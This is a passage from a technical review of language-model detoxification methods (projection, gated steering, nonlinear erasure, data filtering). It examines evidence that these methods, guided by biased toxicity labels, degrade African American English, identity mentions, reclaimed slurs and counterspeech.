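| All in toxicity; in 50 the toxic text has more AAE, in 50 the other text does | 0% | 100% |
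| As in the first row, but 200 toxic texts also have more sexual content | 4% | 14% |

The third row covers the case of the misread tweet, where one pair in five contains no toxicity. Dialect then becomes the second direction, even though ProFS still works well when the labels are swapped in half the pairs.

In the fourth row, AAE is equally common in both halves. A difference in means would contain no dialect, because the 50 positive differences cancel the 50 negative ones. ProFS squares the differences, so they add up. Squaring protects ProFS from swapped labels, but it also means that balancing dialect across the dataset doesn't help, so the two sides of each pair have to match in dialect.

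The last row is more favourable to ProFS. It adds a third axis for sexual content, on which 200 of the toxic texts are higher by 1, including 40 of the 100 that differ in dialect. Sexual content varies more than dialect across the pairs, so it makes up most of the second direction and moves dialect to the third. A real model has many such competing differences. A weak dialect difference could therefore remain after ProFS removes two directions, as it does in GPT-2 medium, but is more likely to fall within the ten it removes from larger models.

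### What the removed directions promote

Whether real pairs contain such differences is an empirical question, and the published vocabulary readouts provide some evidence. The directions that Uppaal and colleagues found in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium promote these tokens:

| Direction | Examples of top tokens | Removed in GPT-2 medium? |
|---|---|---|
| μ | comma, "and", "the", "in" | No, centring protects it |
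| First | Almost all obscenities | Yes |
| Second | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid", obscenities | Yes |
| Third | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" | No |
| Fourth | "nation", "globalization", "continent" | No |

Most of the top tokens in the two removed directions are profanity or insults, as the defenders would expect, and the general topics appear only in directions that the edit leaves alone. (The captions attribute the texts to RealToxicityPrompts, although the description of the method points to Lee and colleagues' pairs, so it isn't clear which texts produced these lists.)

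The second direction is less clean because it includes "really" and "kinda", which are not toxic. A different sample of 500 texts produced them again, along with "REALLY" and "somebody", so they are probably not due to sampling. *Projecting Out the Malice* reports something similar for a small Qwen3 model, where the top direction in layer 21 promotes "kinda" and "gotta" alongside obscenities. In both cases, the non-toxic words are informal, as swearing is.

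An obvious explanation is the source of the pairs. Non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences tend to keep an encyclopaedic tone, while the toxic ones are likely to be more casual. The direction from the non-toxic halves to the toxic ones would then reflect informality as well as toxicity.

Other readouts in *Projecting Out the Malice* fit this explanation. In layer 12 of the same Qwen3 model, the top direction promotes "ratified" and fragments of "municipal" and "international". In the last layer, the top direction there promotes "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". The sign of a direction from singular value decomposition is arbitrary, so a list of top tokens describes only one end of an axis, while projection removes the whole axis. The paper takes such lists as a sign that these layers represent toxicity poorly, but the words could instead be the encyclopaedic end of an axis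 with casual or abusive language at the other. Listing the tokens at both ends would test this.

The Wikipedia pairs may not be the only cause. One of the Qwen3 model's value vectors also promotes "kinda" and "really" along with swear words. The researchers found this vector with a probe trained on Jigsaw's labels. The model may have learned to group casual words with swearing because people often use them together. In that case, better pairs would help only if the model elsewhere represents swearing separately from casual speech.

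In layer 16 of GPT-2 medium, the third direction promotes "genitals" and "sexually", but also "illegally", "nearby" and "adjoining". Uppaal and colleagues class it as toxic, though they remove only two directions from this model. The words for women's bodies that Lee and colleagues found came from vectors similar to their probe, so they don't show what ProFS removes. Still, the two results suggest that both methods of finding toxic directions can pick up sexual vocabulary that a model needs for medical or educational text.

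None of these lists contains a word distinctive of AAE. "Kinda" and "gotta" are common in many varieties of casual English, so the readouts are fairly good evidence that the removed subspace includes informal style, but only indirect evidence about dialect. Removing informal style would still affect AAE to the extent that people write it mostly in casual settings. A more direct test would measure how much of the output vectors for words common in AAE, such as "finna", lies in the removed subspace.

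### Matching the pairs and protecting directions

A defender could accept all of this and repair the method, most directly by choosing better pairs. A hostile AAE text would be paired with a friendly AAE text, and an insult aimed at gay people with a harmless sentence that also mentions gay people. Dialect and identity would then belong to the shared context, as the factor model requires. In the example with 500 pairs, every row would become (1, 0), and the only direction left would be toxicity.

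The readouts suggest matching the paired sentences on casual style and swearing too. "This is damn good" would be a better match for an insult that contains swearing than an encyclopaedic sentence would. If the swearing cancels out, the remaining difference should be closer to hostility. The edit might then be better even if it reduces Detoxify scores less, since Detoxify penalises swearing whatever its intent.

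Matching still requires good labels. Someone has to decide which AAE texts are hostile, and annotators who misread "his ass" will misread it here too. But ProFS needs only a few hundred pairs, which people who know the dialect could check.

Another repair extends centring. ProFS already removes μ from the differences before it looks for toxic directions, and it could remove a dialect direction g in the same step. If P_S is the projection onto the space spanned by μ and all the protected directions, the new matrix is

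T = T⁰(I − P_S),

where T⁰ holds the original differences. Every direction that ProFS then finds is perpendicular to g, so projecting it out leaves g untouched. The dialect direction that *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* computed from tweets and their standard English versions would be a natural candidate for g.

In the centring test, protecting a single direction kept perplexity at 32.5 instead of 94.9, which is encouraging. Holstege and colleagues designed a projection that spares factual information about gender, which is closer to what is needed. Neither result concerns dialect, so applying the idea to AAE remains a proposal.

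Protecting g also means removing less toxicity when toxicity and dialect overlap in the model. If the true toxicity direction has a cosine of 0.4 with g, the edit can remove only the part perpendicular to g, and 16% of the toxicity component remains. A poor estimate of g would also make the method protect the wrong features. For example, if the standard English versions of the tweets also omit the swearing, g will include swearing, and the method will protect it. AAE probably occupies more than one direction, so protecting g alone would leave the others unprotected.

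### Steering only where text looks toxic

Conditional steering accepts that the direction may be impure and limits where the model uses it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to existing steering methods. Their system, DSAS, trains a small probe at each layer to distinguish toxic sentences from harmless ones. As the model processes text, the probe gives each token a value s between 0 and 1, and the representation becomes

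h' = (1 − s)h + sT(h),

where T is any steering method. At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 the steering applies in full.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested three steering methods, but the formula would also work with a projection, giving h' = h − sPh, where s is the gate value. For the friendly AAE text at (0, 1) and the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6) from the first section, ordinary projection moves the text to (−0.48, 0.64). With a gate value of 0.1, the text moves only to (−0.05, 0.96). If the gate wrongly returns 0.7, the text moves to (−0.34, 0.75), and most of the benefit is lost.

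The gate worked as intended when the researchers steered a model away from a harmless concept, bananas. Their control sentences matched the banana sentences in structure. For example, "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" had a counterpart about the domestic cat. They gave the model the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the same vector to every token, the model began to write about computer code. With DSAS, it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

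*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) makes the intervention more selective. DSAS sets how strongly to steer each token, and GAPS also selects which numbers in the token's representation to change. It changes a number only if its values reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples and its current value is more likely among the toxic ones.

The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached while Wikipedia perplexity rose by at most 5% and performance on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by at most 3%. The Gemma 3 results use different prompts from the other two and report the average probability of the correct MMLU answer instead of accuracy.

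| Model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 18.53% | 14.81 | 53.08% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CAA | 4.51% | 15.52 | 51.79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CAA with DSAS | 3.48% | 14.78 | 51.78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 29.39% | 10.66 | 74.19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAA | 14.19% | 11.12 | 73.05% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAA with DSAS | 9.79% | 11.02 | 73.02% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
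| Gemma 3 4B | DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| Gemma 3 4B | DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 |

Both gates clearly improve the trade-off between toxicity and general ability. But the tests of general ability involve predicting Wikipedia sentences and answering academic questions, and such text should be easy for a gate to leave alone. Casual AAE is a harder test because toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag it as abusive.

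The gate is also a toxicity classifier, so it too can learn from biased labels. DSAS trained its gate on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, where the toxicity scores come from Perspective. On 600 other, human-labelled comments, the gate was right 76% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. It never saw labels for individual words, but within a toxic comment it ranked a toxic token above a harmless one about 70% to 76% of the time. That is well above chance, but the gate could still make many mistakes on friendly swearing.

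To test whether a bad training signal would do harm, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also added heavy random noise to the training data. The gate settled at about 0.5 everywhere, which amounts to ordinary steering at half strength. Like the label-flip result, this is only partly reassuring, because consistently biased labels, unlike random noise, would train the gate to classify harmless AAE as toxic with high confidence.

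GAPS has a similar weakness. With 700 examples of each kind, it keeps a number only if that number is higher for a random toxic example than for a random harmless one more than about 61% or less than about 39% of the time. This strict test rules out chance differences, but a number that tracks AAE could still pass if AAE is more common in the toxic examples. The threshold also loosens as the dataset grows, which lets through weaker correlates of toxicity. With 7,000 examples of each kind, anything above about 53% would pass.

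Even so, a gate limits the damage in a way that a permanent edit to the weights can't, because it turns off steering for text it correctly classifies as harmless. Developers can also correct the gate without recomputing the steering direction. If they retrained it on labels from people who know AAE, it could protect friendly AAE even though the direction still contained some dialect.

### Nonlinear erasure

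Projection can remove only information that lies along straight directions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, propose a more general method. They train an encoder to turn a representation x into a new vector z, and a decoder to reconstruct x from z and the label c of the concept to remove. The training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c.

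The first term makes z keep everything the decoder needs apart from the label. The second makes z uninformative about the label, even to a nonlinear classifier. Simai and colleagues prove that if both succeed perfectly, z keeps all the other information in x. This would remove toxicity and leave topic and dialect intact, as defenders of projection want.

However, the proof assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the text, and biased labels break this assumption. If a classifier flags AAE more often than WAE, a text's dialect helps predict its label, so a z that contains no information about the label can't contain full information about the dialect. A perfect nonlinear eraser would therefore have to remove some dialect information, which an ordinary projection might leave in by accident.

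In a simulation of this problem, Simai and colleagues gave each example three hidden features and varied how strongly the concept depended on one of them. The two unrelated features remained almost perfectly recoverable at every level of dependence. The related one became harder to recover as the dependence grew, though most of it remained when the dependence was moderate. Projection might therefore remove little dialect information if the classifier is slightly biased, and much more if it is strongly biased.

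Their experiments on real text are mildly encouraging. Using tweets with race labels estimated from dialect, they erased the race label from BERT's vectors and kept more information about sentiment than the best earlier method that also used no sentiment labels. This suggests that dialect and sentiment are at least partly separable in a model. But detoxification needs to remove toxicity and keep the dialect.

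They also used the method to steer Qwen 2.5 7B away from toxic text. The table compares the method with activation addition, which adds a fixed vector much as CAA does. Topicality measures how similar a continuation is to its prompt.

| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity of the output | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Activation addition, mild | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
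| Nonlinear method, mild | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation addition, strong | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| Nonlinear method, strong | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

The nonlinear method is slightly better at the mild setting, but the output of both methods drifts further from the prompt as they remove more toxicity. Some drift is unavoidable, because staying on topic after an abusive prompt can mean continuing the abuse. But the drift is large enough to suggest that neither method cleanly separates toxicity from topic.

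Training could address the dialect problem by making z independent of the toxicity label within AAE and within WAE separately, rather than across all texts. The encoder could then keep dialect information even if the classifier flags one dialect more often. Developers would need dialect labels, and the method would still remove whatever the classifier wrongly treats as toxic within AAE, including friendly uses of "ass" and the n-word.

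## What has been measured in detoxified models

The clearest evidence that detoxification can damage language by or about minority groups comes from methods other than projection. In 2021, two research teams detoxified language models in several ways, and both found larger losses on AAE and on text about minority groups than on comparison text. Researchers working on projection have since measured mostly other things, so the relevance of the 2021 results depends on how well they carry over to projection.

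### Perplexity and ratings on paired tweets

Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2 medium. All four relied on the labels in Civil Comments, excluding comments that 10% to 50% of annotators had called toxic.

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues the model's training on non-toxic comments only.
- PPLM, which Lee and colleagues used to write toxic text, works here in the opposite direction, pushing the model's representations away from toxicity.
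- GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to lower the probability of next tokens that look toxic.
- Filtering returns the least toxic of ten continuations.

To compare the same content in two dialects, the researchers took AAE tweets that Sophie Groenwold and colleagues had published in 2020 with WAE equivalents, and used Perspective to separate the toxic pairs from the harmless ones. They also collected 1,000 tweets with identity terms, discarding any that Perspective rated as toxic. This screening removed harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly rated as toxic, so the experiment may understate the damage to text of that kind.

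Perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as intended, and less on harmless WAE tweets. It rose more on harmless AAE tweets and identity mentions than on the WAE tweets. Under PPLM, for example, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless WAE tweets and 4.3 on identity mentions.

The most striking figure comes from GeDi. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE tweets was about three times its perplexity on WAE tweets. Under strong GeDi it was almost 400 times as high. The way GeDi combines the two models explains how the gap can grow so large. In outline, it gives each next token a probability proportional to

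p(token) × p(non-toxic | token)^ω,

where ω sets the strength. Suppose that the second model considers an AAE word half as likely to be non-toxic as its WAE counterpart. At ω = 0.3, which Xu and colleagues used in their main comparison, the AAE word becomes 1.2 times less likely relative to the other. At GeDi's default of 30 it becomes about a billion times less likely, and the researchers did find that the default made perplexity nearly infinite. The factor of 400 therefore says more about GeDi at high strength than about detoxification in general.

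Xu and colleagues also prompted the models with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets and generated 30 more tokens for each. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of raters found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than the original model's, and only DAPT avoided a loss of fluency.

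Quality was consistently lower on AAE prompts. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often for AAE prompts as for WAE prompts. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because there were only 100 prompts in all. Raters who did not know AAE might also have favoured continuations that switched to WAE, which would make the drops look smaller than they were.

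Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to biased labels. They also acknowledge a second cause, the mismatch between the training data, which came from comments on news sites, and the test data, which came from Twitter. AAE tweets probably differ from such comments more than WAE tweets do, so adapting a model to comments could hurt AAE even if every label were right. Continuing GPT-2's training on a random sample of comments, toxic ones included, would help separate the two causes, but the experiment had no such control.

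### Training only on text with low toxicity scores

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind removed toxic text before training. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and then trained models of the same design on versions of C4 that excluded documents Perspective scored above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

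The study measured loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 11%. The test texts were Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people from four ethnic groups in the United States, plus tweets that a statistical model had classified as African American English (AAE) or White-aligned English (WAE). Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text, but by different amounts.

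| Text | Loss of the unfiltered model | Larger increase after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Women 3.414, men 3.412 | Women |
| Ethnic groups | Hispanic Americans 3.46, European Americans 3.68 | Hispanic Americans, the most of any group |
| Tweets | AAE 5.53, WAE 4.77 | AAE |

AAE was already harder for the unfiltered model to predict, so filtering widened an existing gap. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest of the four groups to predict, but the loss on them rose most after filtering, which created a disadvantage that the original model did not have.

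Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets, so a filter based on its scores will probably discard AAE disproportionately. AAE already made up only 0.07% of the documents in C4. Having less training data may also account for some of the damage, since a model trained on 22% of the documents has fewer chances to learn anything rare. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the smaller datasets caused overfitting, but they did not train a model on a random 22% of the documents for comparison.

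Ordinary quality checks revealed little of the damage from detoxification. When raters judged continuations of RealToxicityPrompts for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt, every detoxified model scored within four percentage points of the original on all three. But the most heavily filtered model predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

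Perspective also became less reliable as the models became less toxic. Among outputs that it scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unfiltered model to 30.2% for the most heavily filtered one, and the share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Only 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's outputs contained "gay".

Filtering removed much of the real abuse, so the classifier's mistakes made up more of what was left. The filtered model didn't necessarily write about gay people more often. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged outputs and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. Most outputs with toxicity scores above 0.75 after strong detoxification were harmless, according to human raters. A developer who kept tuning such a model to lower its score would increasingly teach it to avoid the word "gay".

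The same problem affects comparisons between dialects. Welbl and colleagues used AAE and WAE tweets as prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective and with human raters.

| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective: chance of at least one toxic continuation | Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| | Filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters: average toxicity | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
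| | Filtered at 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated the continuations of AAE prompts as more toxic both before and after filtering, while the human raters found similar levels for the two dialects. Each human figure comes from 100 samples and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the ratings could have missed a modest difference. The researchers also gave the raters no information about dialect, partly because they did not think a model should produce reclaimed terms. Even so, the ratings suggest that part of the gap in Perspective's scores is classifier error. Someone who trusted those scores would detoxify more strongly to close the gap, but Xu and colleagues found that stronger detoxification widened the difference in perplexity between the dialects.

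### How a small loss gap can hide a large bias

Welbl and colleagues also proved that loss can fail to reveal a bias. Their proof concerns a filter that draws a text x from a model and accepts it with probability c(x), trying again after each rejection. To keep the filter from running forever, c(x) is never lower than some small number ε. The filtered system produces x with probability

p'(x) = p(x)c(x) / Z,

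where Z is the average acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, p'(x) can't be lower than εp(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n.

If a classifier flagged every text about a female actor and ε were one in 100 million, the system would produce almost no such text. But the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 18.4/100, or about 0.18, which corresponds to a 20% increase in perplexity. On a 1,000-token text, perplexity would rise by less than 2%.

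A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one is weak evidence of fairness. For a system that returned the least toxic of four samples, the researchers calculated that loss rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for every gender and ethnic group they tested. Those increases would have to be small whatever the classifier did, so they don't show that it treated the groups evenly.

The proof covers filtering, not projection. Still, an average over many tokens can hide the effect of any method that makes a few words much less likely. For example, the rise in GPT-2 medium's perplexity on Wikipedia after ProFS is equivalent to a 0.09 increase in loss. Loss would rise by the same amount if one token in 50 became 90 times less likely and nothing else changed.

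### One classifier, two ways of using it

The studies so far compare methods that differ in many ways at once. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, included two methods that share a toxicity classifier. They selected 175 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts that contain a gendered word, made a second version of each by replacing the word with its counterpart, and compared what the models wrote for the two versions. Perplexity here is computed on the models' output with a larger GPT-2, as a measure of how natural the text is. The gap is the difference in perplexity between the outputs for the two versions, and the last column divides that gap by the overall perplexity.

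| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Gender gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 71.4% | 24.57 | 5.50 | 22% |
| DAPT | 52.6% | 32.57 | 6.35 | 19% |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 30.82 | 6.26 | 20% |
| PPLM | 70.9% | 34.95 | 10.46 | 30% |
| UDDIA, detoxification only | 28.3% | 22.84 | 2.84 | 12% |
| UDDIA, detoxification and debiasing | 10.0% | 22.72 | 3.10 | 14% |

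DExperts adjusts the next-token probabilities with two smaller models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. The researchers developed UDDIA themselves.

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing detoxification methods make the gap between groups worse. The perplexity gap between genders did grow in absolute terms under DAPT, DExperts and PPLM. But DAPT and DExperts raised perplexity for both genders, and their gaps are slightly smaller than the original model's in relative terms. Only PPLM clearly made the gap worse, and it barely reduced toxicity.

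UDDIA detoxifies text using the same classifier as PPLM. During generation, it adjusts only a small set of parameters in the upper layers, and if the text becomes too unnatural, it starts again with fewer layers. UDDIA reduced toxicity much more than PPLM did, and it halved the gender gap, which PPLM had doubled. How a method applies a classifier can therefore matter as much as which classifier it uses, which is encouraging for defenders of projection.

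Some measures improved, but detoxification alone widened the gap in how favourably the model portrayed men and women from 0.81 to 1.14. Adding an objective that balances the two genders reduced the gap to 0.24. The comparison is limited because it treats gender as binary and uses only 175 pairs of prompts.

Another method in the experiment, A-INLP, adapts iterative nullspace projection to text generation, but it removes gender rather than toxicity. It raised perplexity from 24.57 to 87.04 and the gender gap to 25.14. Yang and colleagues suspect that projections learned from other text did not suit these prompts. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell to 36.0%, but much of the output was probably too incoherent to be insulting.

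### How far the older results apply to projection

PPLM is the closest of these methods to projection because it works on the model's representations and uses a classifier to find its direction. That direction can therefore pick up dialect or identity terms, for the same geometric reasons that critics of projection give. The other methods are less similar. Filtering leaves the model unchanged, GeDi and DExperts change the output probabilities, and DAPT and filtered training change what the model learns. Their results support the general claim that biased labels can cause uneven losses by several routes, but they can't show how large the losses from projection would be.

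The PPLM results are a better guide to steering along a probe direction than to ProFS. PPLM learns directly from labelled comments, where people mention identity terms in both abuse and ordinary conversation, whereas the Wikipedia-based pairs behind ProFS probably contain little AAE. PPLM also recomputes its adjustment as the text develops and, like steering but unlike projection, can keep applying it when no insult is present.

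PPLM also had a stronger effect overall than ProFS. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 even on harmless WAE tweets, while ProFS raised it by 9% on Wikipedia. On identity mentions, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3, which is about twice the increase in loss seen on WAE tweets, since loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If the same ratio held for ProFS, its 9% would become about 19% on identity mentions. This is only a rough guess, because the ratio may not hold for another method and Wikipedia may not be a fair substitute for WAE tweets. But it suggests looking for a moderate effect rather than one near GeDi's factor of 400.

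The evidence on PPLM is also mixed. Welbl and colleagues tested it on prompts from general web text and discarded its most repetitive outputs. Their raters judged 96% of the rest consistent with the prompt, compared with 92% for the unmodified model. For AAE prompts, the only available ratings are those Xu and colleagues collected, in which PPLM did worse than the unmodified model.

The three studies also used only models from 2021 or earlier, none with more than 1.4 billion parameters. A larger model may represent hostility and dialect more separately, which would reduce the losses. But it may also have learned more AAE, and so could lose more of it.

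### What projection and steering papers measured instead

Published tests of projection, steering or sparse-autoencoder detoxification on dialect, identity mentions or counterspeech (replies that condemn hate, often by quoting it) are hard to find. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls it a central ethical concern that detoxification may misread dialect and suppress legitimate speech about identity, but it is a review with no experiments of its own.

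*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) comes closest to a test by group. It introduced SASA, a method that separates toxic from non-toxic text in a subspace of the model's own representations and uses the separation to adjust next-token probabilities. The researchers used 776 prompts about American actresses and 776 about American actors. An unmodified Llama model gave toxic continuations for 6.6% of the prompts about women and 3.1% of those about men, and SASA balanced the two rates.

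That is an improvement, but the metric covers only how often the model insults each group. A model that answered every prompt about an actress with a harmless but irrelevant sentence would also score well. A test for the loss that critics predict would need to check whether the model can still write well about actresses.

Other papers report toxicity along with one or more general checks.

| Method | Main checks other than toxicity | Text used for them |
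|---|---|---|
| Probe subtraction, Lee and colleagues | Perplexity | Wikipedia |
| ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues | Perplexity, seven standard tests, two questions about offensive words | Wikipedia and test questions |
| GloSS, Duan and colleagues and *Projecting Out the Malice* | Perplexity, fluency, consistency, general ability | Wikipedia for perplexity |
| REPO, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Perplexity, MMLU | Wikipedia and academic questions |
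| Sparse autoencoders, Goyal and colleagues | Fluency, general benchmarks, a few questions about offensive words | The model's output and test questions |
| DSAS and GAPS | Perplexity, MMLU | Wikipedia and academic questions |
| Nonlinear erasure, Simai and colleagues | Perplexity, similarity to the prompt | The model's output |

In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) steered two models of about 2 billion parameters each, using directions derived from Jigsaw's comments. The simplest method, adding a single difference-in-means vector, removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity at high strength but raised the output's median perplexity by about a third. Makarov also measured repetition, because repetitive text can have low perplexity, but did not measure the effect on text by or about marginalised groups.

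Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the vectors that represent the user's prompt until Perspective scores the model's answer below 0.5. On GPT-2 Large, the share of especially provocative prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. These results were also scored with Perspective, although a separate check with Detoxify confirmed that the method works. They also tested the method on all 23,679 prompts in BOLD, a dataset built to compare how models write about different genders, races, religions, professions and political views, but their main results are overall averages that don't compare the groups.

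Perplexity on Wikipedia can miss a lot of damage to how a model handles dialect. Suppose an edit makes words found only in AAE 1,000 times less likely, and those words make up a tenth of the tokens in a set of AAE tweets. Perplexity on the tweets would double, but it would not change on Wikipedia articles that contain none of those words. The rise in Wikipedia perplexity from 15.76 to 17.37 that *Projecting Out the Malice* reports for Gemma 2 9B could therefore accompany a much larger rise on AAE tweets, or none.

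Tests such as MMLU have a similar limit. A model could keep its score while avoiding all mention of a gay and lesbian film festival or misreading a question written in AAE. The questions about offensive words that Uppaal and Goyal and their colleagues asked come closer to measuring such failures, but none tests whether the model can follow a conversation that uses a slur.

Perplexity scores may even make a harm, the loss of the user's dialect, look like an improvement. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that all six models it tested assigned lower perplexity to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one, even after an AAE opening. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a perplexity of 123.9 on AAE continuations and 26.7 on standard English ones. If such a model is used to score a detoxified model's answers, those that drop the user's dialect will tend to look more fluent than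 those that keep it.

### A dialect direction in current models

The same 2026 study provides the best evidence that a linear edit could affect AAE in recent models. The researchers gave each of the six models the beginning of an AAE tweet and had it choose between an AAE continuation and a standard English one. Adding their dialect direction raised the share of AAE choices from 30%–44% to 50%–66% across the models.

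The change was fairly specific to dialect. After a standard English opening, the models chose the matching continuation about as often as before, and their scores on MMLU and a mathematics test changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Three native AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered text for 200 AAE openings. They judged the steered text the better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered text in 9.8%. The judges belonged to the research team, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference because they did not know which text was steered.

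Steering also changed how the models interpreted AAE. The researchers asked each model to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, first in AAE and then in standard English. Phi-4 gave both versions the same label 74% of the time without steering and 86% with it, and agreement rose in the other five models too. This suggests that models use information in the direction to understand AAE as well as to write it.

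If adding the direction helps, subtracting it would probably do the opposite, and the researchers warn that reversing it could amplify bias. Subtracting or projecting out a toxicity direction that tilts towards AAE would have some of the same effect. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did not examine toxicity, so it doesn't show that toxicity directions tilt this way.

The study also found that current models tend towards standard English even before detoxification. A detoxified model that answers AAE in standard English may be doing what it did before. A fair test therefore has to compare each model with its own unedited version, as Welbl and colleagues did when they measured the change in loss.

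## Whether a model should lose reclaimed slurs

Detoxification should not make a model worse at everyday African American English (AAE). Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because some researchers think a language model shouldn't write them at all. But a reason to stop a model from volunteering a slur may not justify stopping it from continuing a user's text that contains one, or from understanding one. Toxicity classifiers, whose labels guide most detoxification methods, also handle these words badly.

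### Reclaimed slurs and toxicity scores

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, studied "mock impoliteness", the insults that LGBTQ people exchange without hostility, partly to cope with hostility from others. They used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. This partly reflects what Perspective is designed to measure, which is rudeness, and a white nationalist can argue for racial exclusion politely. But a platform that used these scores to decide whom to moderate first would moderate some of the drag queens before the white nationalists.

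In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) compared hostile and harmless uses of slurs more directly. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote test sentences for the problems they identified. They kept only clear cases, where at least four of five annotators accepted the label. For example, "That's only natural for a queer like you" is labelled hateful and "We fought hard for queer rights" is not. The table gives the share of sentences that each system marked as hateful. SiftNinja was a commercial moderation service.

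| Type of sentence | BERT model 1 | BERT model 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmless, with a reclaimed slur | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Harmless, with swearing | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless, quoting hate to condemn it | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |

Every system flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as slurs used hatefully. The comparison is rough, because there were only 81 reclaimed sentences and the two sets may not contain the same mix of slurs, but it gives no sign that any system distinguished the two uses. SiftNinja flagged only 7.9% of plain statements of hatred, such as "I hate" followed by a group's name, so it was mostly reacting to particular words.

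Harmless swearing caused almost no errors, probably in part because the test was about hate rather than rudeness. Sabadin and colleagues suggest it is also because classifiers' training data contains plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

### Quoting a slur to oppose it

People who oppose hate speech often have to repeat it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, as when quoting someone else. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers make this distinction. They paired hateful statements with replies by human experts, such as one that traces the charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20.0% of the replies and missed 36.7% of the hateful statements, while GPT-4, a leading model at the time, flagged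 8.9% and missed 20.0%.

Perspective's error rate on these replies is far below the 84.4% in HateCheck, probably because the HateCheck sentences quote a whole hateful statement and contain little else. In the study's data, the longest run of words a reply shared with the statement it answered averaged only 3.4 words.

GPT-4's error rate varied with the group under discussion. It wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hate against Jewish people and 1.2% of replies to hate against women. It also made more mistakes on replies with quotation marks, which should make a mention obvious, flagging 28.6% of them compared with 7.2% of replies without. These percentages imply that only about seven replies contained quotation marks, but the pattern also appeared in a larger set of replies to misinformation. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote more severe language.

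Better instructions fixed most of the errors. When the researchers' prompt explained the distinction, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 flagged only 1.6% of the replies. It still caught 77.6% of the hateful statements, compared with 80.0% before.

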